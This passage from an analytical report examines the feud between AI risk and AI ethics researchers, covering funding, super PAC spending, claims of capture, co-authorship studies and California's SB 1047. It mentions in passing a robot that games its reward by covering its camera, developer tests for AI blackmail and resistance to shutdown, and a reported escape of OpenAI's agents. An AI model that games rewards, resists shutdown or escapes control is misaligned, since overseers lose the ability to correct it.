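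Some lawmakers have adopted the distraction claim. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. If attention is scarce, such advice may draw some of it away from extinction, a complaint that Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) records in Washington.

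### When one alarm raises another

Fear of extinction could also make people more worried about AI's other harms. Suppose a legislature spends 100 hours a year on AI, 90 of them on present harms. If alarm about extinction persuades it to spend 200 hours, 80 of them on extinction, the share for present harms falls from 90% to 60%, but the time spent on them rises from 90 hours to 120. The extra hours have to be taken from other issues, which is why Richards and colleagues also worry that climate change and pandemics will get less attention.

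There is a little experimental evidence that talk of extinction also raises concern about present harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms. The increase was smaller in the third study and no longer statistically significant after adjustment, so it may not be real. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes much too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

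The two kinds of harm may also be connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI does now could make other existential risks worse. Anyone who accepts that has a reason to work on present harms, even if they care only about extinction. Brauner and Chan, who think AI could be catastrophic, argued in *Time* (2023) that people should talk about present harms too.

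People who share both concerns can still face conflicts, because a rule that helps with one danger can make another harder to address. Richards and colleagues give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, which might keep a dangerous system from spreading but would also make AI less transparent and could protect monopolies. Lawmakers would have to choose even if they had unlimited time and cared about both dangers equally.

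## Who pays each side, and does the money explain what they say?

A ban on openly released AI models would help companies that sell access to closed ones, whether or not it improved safety. Critics therefore want to know who pays the people proposing such rules, and risk researchers want to know who pays the critics. A salary may change a person's opinion, but money can also affect a debate without corrupting anyone, because a funder can find people who already hold an opinion and pay them to work on it full time.

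### The research money

The largest funder of AI risk research is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

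Other funders are growing too, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on a forum for effective altruists.

| Funder of AI risk work | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

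Only the first row comes from the funder's own accounts, and several of the other figures are guesses. The bulletin's compiler estimated Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the amount Longview moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes, and the $250 million is an estimate of the share for AI safety. With the smaller funders in the bulletin, the total for 2026 is roughly $1.8 billion, including some double counting where funders pass money to each other.

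On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money in 2025 and will still supply more than half in 2026. A researcher whose ideas it finds unpromising has few other places to go for a large grant. The OpenAI Foundation's money raises a different problem, because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Part of the budget for studying AI's dangers therefore now depends on OpenAI's value.

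Governments began with much smaller sums. Britain announced £100 million in 2023 for a taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and Congress allowed the American AI Safety Institute up to $10 million for fiscal 2024. These early figures are a poor guide to present spending.

Foundations more concerned with present harms have also promised less. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar, formed a coalition that will spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, and some of the money is for the arts, education and work rather than research on AI's harms. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund for the coalition, according to Omidyar Network. The fund gave $500,000 each to nine organisations, including the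 AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026). Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution was 320 times as large as each of these grants.

AI ethics researchers can fairly say that the other camp has far more money, but technology fortunes also help fund their own. Omidyar's money came from eBay, and the Packard Foundation's, another coalition member, came from Hewlett-Packard.

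### The election money

Super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums, are the most visible part of the industry's political spending. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White, that super PACs concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the cryptocurrency industry's spending as $170 million.

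The $79 million includes money from both sides of the regulation debate. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and had just over $20 million left after the election. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

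According to *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026), Meta separately put $65 million into four super PACs, which were most active in states considering AI laws or limits on data centres, and later took $25 million back.

The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined figure slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but did not get a nominee who opposed regulation. In November, most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost, though Leading the Future had put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Those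 results are weak evidence of what voters thought about extinction risk, because the anger Chow (2026) describes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* was mainly about data centres.

### The advisers in Washington

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices, committees and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He raised the concern that this network was pushing lawmakers to put an AI apocalypse ahead of other problems, and that the resulting rules might benefit leading AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given one of them, OpenAI, $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in another, Anthropic.

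Bordelon's facts about the payments matter because a legislator should know who pays an adviser. If the money also explains the advisers' beliefs, people who never received any should be much less worried about AI risk. AI Impacts' surveys count against that, since they found such worry common among researchers, most of them academics. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic did not create Open Philanthropy's interest in the subject either, since the funder was already making grants on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic existed.

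But the network could change the advice Washington hears even if every adviser is sincere. Suppose a city has 50 advisers on AI, of whom 5 fear a catastrophe, and a donor pays for 20 more who share that fear. The alarmed share rises from 10% to 36%, though nobody has changed their mind. A legislator who judges expert opinion by how many advisers are worried would then be misled. Showing that the advisers changed policy would require comparing offices that had them with similar offices that did not, and Bordelon did not make that comparison.

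Critics revived the theme in 2026. In Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are everywhere among both the people building AI and those warning about it. Their agreement, like that of any close circle, is weak evidence unless outsiders reach the same conclusion.

### Doom as a sales pitch

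Critics more often accuse AI companies of talking about extinction for profit. Some think the talk is hype, because technology that could end the world sounds powerful and therefore worth buying. Others think the companies want regulatory capture, in the form of rules that only large firms can afford to follow.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, the journalist Kayser-Bril (2026) gives a careful version of the argument that warnings about future dangers serve AI companies. Tobacco companies kept asking for more evidence of harm, whereas he thinks AI companies raise so many future dangers that the documented ones look small. He points out that executives including Elon Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause and did not pause. That September, the president of the European Commission,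 Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and moments later praised the voluntary rules designed by American companies. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives opportunistically kept telling a story they saw was working than that they had a secret plan. Musk's behaviour fits this well, since he registered a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic fit it less well, because they didn't sign that letter. The sequence in Brussels is only a correlation. Von der Leyen could have weakened the Act for other reasons, such as fear of falling behind the United States.

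Alexander answered such accusations in October 2026, calling the stories of a corporate plot "clearly false". Besides citing the surveys, he argues that the warnings began before there was anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

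That year Amodei also hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories under an international body. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win. Nine years later Amodei was giving money to Public First, and Brockman was giving money to Leading the Future. Hedley's recollection may be unfair to Brockman, but it suggests that the two men disagreed long before they made these donations.

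Alexander also lists people who gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. People who want to raise a company's share price do not usually behave like this. However, people who leave AI companies can get funding elsewhere, since Coefficient Giving now encourages staff at these companies to found safety organisations and offers to pay for them.

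This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but Alexander claims more than it supports. He counts Geoffrey Hinton as unaffiliated with any major AI company just after telling readers that Hinton left Google to speak out. He says that company employees are no more likely than outsiders to raise the alarm, but he gives only examples of people who did so, not rates for either group. Amodei's early worries also don't explain Musk's motives, or why a company chooses to publicise a sincere worry in a particular month. Someone could sincerely believe the warnings and still be the opportunist Kayser-Bril describes.

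Alexander's remaining argument, that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", is his weakest, because companies do adopt foolish strategies. Still, frightening the public does invite strict regulation, and Kayser-Bril himself notes that the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

### Who gains from the rules

Capture is easier to test by looking at the rules a company supports. Suppose compliance costs every AI developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $50 million, so the larger company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety. A legislature can prevent this by exempting small developers, and the RAISE Act applies only to the largest ones. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say which rule they mean and who would have to obey it.

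OpenAI's record does not fit the simplest version of the theory. Its head, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 to license the most powerful models, as a company seeking protection from rivals might. But by 2026 its president was funding Leading the Future, a network that aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A company that wants only to lower its own costs could do both, asking for rules when they look mild or distant and fighting them when they become specific. Leading the Future's campaign is also an industry's attempt to shape rules in its own interest, and it does not depend on frightening anyone.

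Anthropic is a harder case, because its interests and its stated beliefs favor the same actions. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) disputes the view that companies afraid of AI should stop unilaterally. If a global pause proves impossible, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They would use their lead to do safety research, then release a superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up. Someone who sincerely fears extinction could therefore want Anthropic to win the race, as its shareholders do.

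In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) replies that this plan is functionally the same as the openly nationalist case for racing ahead. In both, the speakers think powerful AI is dangerous, consider themselves the good guys and conclude that they should build it first. Buterin regards Alexander as a personal hero and does not doubt his honesty, but he objects that honest people with this belief will do much of what dishonest people would.

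Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, looks at Anthropic's conduct. When Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, Legum found his remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was slowing down. Amodei had asked for the leading companies to give outside evaluators employee-like access to their models, and outsiders can check whether Anthropic does so.

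Some critics make no claim about motives. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, thinks the more immediate danger is that AI's builders will decide how they are governed. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) makes the libertarian argument that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI less transparent and more concentrated. Either argument could be right even if the warnings are sincere and well founded, so believing Amodei about the danger gives a legislator no reason to let Anthropic draft the law.

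### Critics for hire

Risk researchers and their allies make the matching accusation that their critics speak for the companies that pay them. The most specific claims concern the Leading the Future network. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign website against the network, alleges that the network paid TikTok influencers to stoke fear of an AI race with China, funded a news site on which AI programs pose as human reporters, and ran a fake account named "Jonathan Doomer" that called for political violence in order to frame activists. The campaigners link to journalists and watchdogs for each claim, but they also say they want to make the network "toxic", so these remain an opponent's allegations.

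Even if these claims are all true, they concern paid publicity, and we learn little from them about the scholars who criticise AI risk research. If industry money explained those scholars' views, we would expect them to take positions that suit the industry, and few people without its money to agree with them. AI ethics researchers don't fit this pattern. Gebru's institute runs on foundation grants and wants AI companies held responsible for the harm they do. Kayser-Bril doesn't fit it either, because the distraction claim is part of his argument for regulating the same companies.

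The accusation is stronger against critics who own part of the industry. Andreessen published his attack on AI risk researchers two years before Leading the Future existed, so he wasn't repeating the network's position. But he was already investing in technology companies, and he may have invested because he believed in the technology or defended it because he had invested. Timing can't settle which explanation is right for him, whereas Amodei was worried before he had a company. Andreessen's financial interest is a good reason to check his claims, but it doesn't justify ignoring his questions about evidence.

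### Has the dispute moved money?

Politicians have tried at least once to use criticism of AI risk research to influence its funding. In December 2023 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up the American AI Safety Institute and planning to fund outside research. They complained that findings in AI safety were often "self-referential" and had not received enough criticism from experts. They wanted NIST to choose recipients on scientific merit, as a funding agency should in any field. The letter's effect is unclear, and no grant is known to have gone to a different recipient because of it. Congress provided money for the institute three months after the letter, and in April 2024 the government appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI risk researcher, as the institute's head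 of AI safety.

The stated reasons for two big philanthropic commitments also give no sign that either camp's attacks prompted them. Coefficient Giving attributes its growth to rapid progress in AI, the chance that transformative systems will arrive within a few years, and a wish to prepare the field for new donors. Humanity AI's founders describe AI developers as the problem. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) quotes the MacArthur Foundation's president as saying, "The stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies." Funders may, however, leave their less flattering reasons out of such announcements.

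Political donors have reacted to each other. Sledge reports that Public First's founders set it up to counter Leading the Future's influence. In July 2026 its advocacy arm began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The two networks also spent directly against each other in the Bores race.

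Brockman's cancelled donation is the clearest case of criticism stopping a payment. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that he and his wife had promised Leading the Future $50 million, and that he backed out of part of it after intense criticism. Anastasakos puts the cancelled donation at $25 million. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, draws on the company's internal messages and attributes the reversal to pressure from its own staff. AI risk researchers can't claim sole credit, because the wider backlash against Leading the Future was broad and QuitGPT's coalition of more than 50 groups includes environmental and labour organisers.

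Meta's refunds came in July and August 2026, also a bad time for the industry's reputation. A spokesperson called them "adjustments" and would not say more, so only the timing suggests that the dispute had anything to do with them. The dispute may not explain Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats in the autumn either. Observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but the observers attributed the unpopularity to data centres and jobs as well as the fear that AI might "kill us all".

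## How has the dispute shaped what researchers study?

AI risk researchers and AI ethics researchers rarely write papers together or discuss each other's ideas in print, though they have good reasons to work together. Both want to know why a neural network gives the answers it does, and both complain that the standard tests of AI systems often fail to measure what they are meant to. They may keep apart because of hostility, or because they trained in different subjects and have few chances to meet.

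### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "deepfakes". They then used a language model to read the title and abstract of each paper that matched a keyword and discard those mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

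Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matches by the total number of safety and ethics keywords it matches. A score of 1 makes a paper "pure" safety, 0 makes it pure ethics, and anything in between makes it "mixed". For example, a paper that matches five safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 5/6, so it is mixed. They scored authors the same way, by combining each author's papers. The safety list includes ordinary engineering terms such as "testing", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", so someone who makes image classifiers more reliable can count as a safety author without having any opinion about extinction.

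Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of the co-author ties in their network join two people from the same camp, and they describe these people as exclusively focused on either safety or ethics. Yet by their own count, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers are mixed. If 83.1% of ties joined exclusively focused authors, mixed authors could be involved in at most 17% of ties. That is hard to believe, because people who publish a lot have more chances to match both lists and also tend to have more co-authors.

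Two other figures in the study explain the discrepancy. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% are with another safety author, and the equivalent figure for ethics authors is 68.2%. Suppose the network contains only these two kinds of author, with 100 ties between the camps.

- Those 100 ties are 26.5% of the ties involving a safety author. There are therefore about 377 such ties, 277 of them within safety.
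- They are also 31.8% of the ties involving an ethics author. There are therefore about 314 of these, 214 of them within ethics.
- The total is 277 + 214 + 100 = 591 ties, and 491 of them, or 83.1%, stay within a camp.

This matches the published figure exactly, so the calculation seems to have had no category for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller apparently either left them out or assigned them to the nearer camp, and they don't explain which. Leaving them out would remove the people who work on both subjects, while assigning them to a camp would count someone with nine safety keywords and eight ethics keywords as a safety researcher. Random ties between two camps of these sizes would stay within a camp only about 51% of the time, so the two subjects still attract somewhat different groups of collaborators.

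The study's abstract also states that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps, but the underlying result is about authors, not papers. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety authors to ethics authors, and found that 88.1% of them pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. In many networks, most connections run through a few well-connected people, so this figure alone doesn't show that the links between the camps are unusually fragile. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so the division between the camps accounts for less than two percentage points of it.

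They also calculated how many pairs of authors a chain of co-authors connects within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If authors were assigned to the two camps at random, five steps would connect 21.5% of the pairs with one author from each camp, so there is some separation. But at five steps, an ethics author is slightly more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. Ethics researchers are also poorly connected to each other, which the dispute with AI safety can't explain.

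Roytburg and Miller suggest that two arguments lie behind the gap, the distraction claim and the engineers' complaint that calls for justice are too vague to build into a system. They did not test whether either argument had kept researchers apart. They could have compared safety and ethics with two fields that have no quarrel, such as computer vision and machine translation, or the years before the pause letter of March 2023 with the years after it.

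### Four ways to treat the other field

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined what papers discuss rather than who wrote them. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 papers on AI safety, including unreviewed work from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. They sorted the papers into four modes of engagement, leaving out 19 whose full text they could not get.

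| Mode | How the paper treats the other field | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Ignores it or mentions it in passing | Low | Low | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Sets its concerns alongside the paper's own without discussing its positions | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Discusses disagreements and looks for shared problems | High | High | 59 |
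| Radical confrontation | Rejects its framing or tries to discredit it | High | Low | 32 |

GPT-6 Luna, a language model, scored every paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement ranges from 1 for a paper that never addresses the other field to 4 for one whose central topic is the other field's positions. Integration ranges from 1 for a paper that stays within its own field, or treats the other only as an opponent, to 4 for one that builds a joint framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high.

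To check the model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, including 100 the model had labelled disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is modest. Where they disagreed with the model, they read its explanation and changed their own scores if they found it convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but the revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

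The small categories are also sensitive to classification errors. Even if all 100 of the disengaged papers checked were classified correctly, up to 3% of the rest could still be misclassified at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about 100 papers, three times as many as are in the radical confrontation category.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a deliberate refusal to engage, but the scores can't detect a refusal. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and many have no reason to. A paper on how a robot can explore a room without breaking anything, for example, has little reason to discuss facial recognition. Most of the 95.4% is probably ordinary specialisation, although it could also include people who avoid the other field because they expect abuse.

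Radical confrontation is rare in both fields, but more common in AI ethics (26 papers, 1.48%) than in AI safety (6 papers, 0.34%). This agrees with Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to step back come mostly from AI ethics. Even these 32 papers may not be attacks on anyone's right to be heard, because a paper that rejects the other field's position purely on evidence can get the same scores. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put in this mode the argument that people who fear losing control of AI presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, which is a testable claim about the systems.

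The low count mostly shows that people express their hostility elsewhere. *Nature*'s complaint about doomsday talk was an editorial, Andreessen's attack was an essay on a company website, and Alexander challenged Pinker on X. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not include social media or the online forums where risk researchers often argue. Reviewers may also make authors remove insults, and authors who want a paper accepted have reason to leave them out. A student could therefore find little abuse in the research literature and still know which colleagues to avoid.

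The subjects on which the fields meet are further evidence of specialisation. About 31% of the papers in both critical bridging and radical confrontation deal with moral reasoning as a way to make AI safer, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of these 91 papers deals with adversarial robustness, a system's ability to withstand deliberate tampering, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Researchers can make a model harder to tamper with without first settling whose values it should serve.

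Specialisation can still have drawbacks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote a paper reporting that methods for reducing a language model's toxic output can bias it against marginalised groups. A safety team that measures only toxicity would count such a method as a success, and an ethics team that measures only bias might not know that the method caused it.

### Training, time and money

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about why researchers choose their methods. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what keeps them from doing studies with human participants, and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and effects on their careers only 0.93. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people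 using AI.

Technical researchers collaborated outside their discipline less often than the others, but the groups largely agreed on how serious four risks were, including human extinction. Bo and colleagues conclude that a lack of access to knowledge and people, rather than disagreement about what matters, separates safety from ethics. Their sample probably makes relations look better than they are, because they recruited mainly from a conference that brings the two fields together, and people who despise the other side are unlikely to go. They also asked about research methods, not about the quarrel over extinction.

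Some interviewees changed their work to avoid scorn. One theoretical researcher avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as "'woman' research". A doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks included social questions but made the thesis look like ordinary AI research. In both cases, the pressure came from technical colleagues who looked down on a method or subject, rather than from the opposing camp in the dispute over AI risk.

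### Concrete problems

Scorn probably influenced AI risk research more a decade ago, when it came mostly from mainstream AI researchers. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics until quite recently dismissed alignment work as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the suspicion to what people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

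From about 2014, researchers worried about superintelligence began to publish technical agendas that other computer scientists could work on. One of the first, from 2014, was titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. The most influential was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five colleagues. They wrote about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from the poor design of real AI systems. Their main example was an office cleaning robot, and they divided its possible failures into five research problems:

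- **Negative side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking:** it earns a reward for seeing no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight:** its owner can't inspect every job it does.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out new ways to clean, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor.

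Each problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has a more frightening version. The paper illustrates negative side effects with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase. Bostrom's example of a superintelligent machine that destroys humanity while making paperclips is the same problem on a far larger scale. A researcher could work on the robot's problem without believing the paperclip scenario, and could publish the result at a normal conference. The paper was also an answer to Andrew Ng's complaint that nobody could work productively on a danger so remote.

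Fear of ridicule may have been one reason for writing this way. When Critch and Krueger (2020) looked back at the agendas in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, they knew of none that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Drawing on their own judgement as insiders, they suggested four possible reasons. Only one was about reputation: science fiction and sensational news reports had put some academics off the subject. The others were that no single researcher can easily pursue the safety of everyone alive and yet to be born, that computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their work might do, and that most of the relevant research also applied to smaller problems, which made better examples.

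The approach brought risk researchers into established institutions. By 2021, AI safety still had no conference of its own, but the largest AI conferences regularly held workshops on it, according to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021). Drexler's supporters had also toned down their warnings, but they never got mainstream chemists to work on their problem.

Risk researchers may have lost attention for the worst cases. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, reviewed 383 papers found by November 2023. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes the problem of building a machine that lets people correct it. The search method partly explains this, because it looked for "robust" as well as "safe" and "align", and left out the forums where many risk researchers publish. Since then, developers'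 tests for blackmail and resistance to shutdown have brought the more alarming questions back into technical work, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made those questions much harder to dismiss as science fiction.

### A field with its own institutions

Risk researchers also built institutions outside the universities. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton, whose work Narayanan and Kapoor cite against the AI safety community, studied how they did it. A summary from CITP, the team's research centre, lists four activities that hold the community together: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed's team found that members relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that these close ties risked creating a monoculture.

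In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed describes how people entered the AI safety field. Many had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it. Ahmed openly criticizes the field, saying that universities and other institutions "fell for this hype". Her team also started with recipients of money from the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived donor with close ties to effective altruism, so it was likely to find people with those ties. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that hardly anyone has studied the AI ethics community in the same way. Without such a study, nobody can tell which of these habits are peculiar to AI safety and which are normal in a small new field.

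Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, also reports that AI safety is insular, which makes Ahmed's account more credible. But its interviews suggest that hostility is only part of the reason. Peer review takes months in a field where models change within weeks, and universities can't afford to train the largest models. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that risk researchers outside universities gave for not publishing at the usual conferences. They said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and were too busy, but none of them blamed unfair reviewers.

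This insularity has affected the research. Many newcomers to AI safety work on mechanistic interpretability, tracing how the internal parts of a neural network produce its answers. Established language researchers complain that these newcomers ignore the existing literature and reinvent its methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. This is a disagreement among risk researchers, and Hendrycks's explanation suggests that employers and funders can affect the choice of topics more than critics do.

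Companies also influence what their staff study. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they doubted they would be allowed to publish. The dispute may have made companies more nervous about such papers, but any business has reason to hide its products' faults even without such a dispute.

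Some risk researchers now want to bring back outside checks. *an alignment journal coming soon* announces a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research, with paid reviewers and fast decisions, because its founders think existing journals and conferences serve the subject badly. The journal could make the work more rigorous, but reviewers drawn only from the alignment community would share its blind spots.

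### Who may use the word "safety"?

The two camps also disagree about what counts as AI safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers work on biased hiring software, privacy and misinformation as well as work on rogue machines. They think most safety researchers would accept it, but that in practice many use the term mainly for work on catastrophes that future systems could cause.

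The definition matters because a field's boundaries help determine what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments invite as experts. A narrow definition of safety can be monopolization in Gieryn's sense, since it excludes ethics researchers when a government asks for advice on "AI safety". A wide one can be expansion, because it gives them a claim on money and institutions that risk researchers built. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want people to judge each project on its merits, whatever kind of harm it addresses. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend a wide definition on more practical grounds, arguing that if the public comes to equate safety with preventing extinction, people who doubt that AI will cause extinction may resist all safety measures.

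Risk researchers can reasonably object that a wide definition of safety hides how little work goes into the worst cases. Suppose a company spends $100 million on "safety", with $95 million for filtering offensive output and $5 million for keeping control of its most capable models. The total is accurate under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but it would mislead a legislator who wanted to know about loss of control. Critch and Krueger avoided this problem by using a separate term, "existential safety", for preventing human extinction. They also argued that fairness and accountability could become necessary for human survival once AI systems were powerful enough, so their term did not exclude ethics researchers.

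## What part did these attacks play in the veto of California's SB 1047?

Unlike researchers, who can leave the word "safety" vague, lawmakers who regulate it have to say which harms they mean. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a California bill about catastrophes that AI might cause. In July he told Fortune (2024), "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is." The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

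### What the bill required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to very expensive models. It covered a model if training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

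Before training a model, developers would have had to protect it from theft, be able to shut down every copy they controlled, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and the bill barred them from releasing it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required them to hire independent auditors every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

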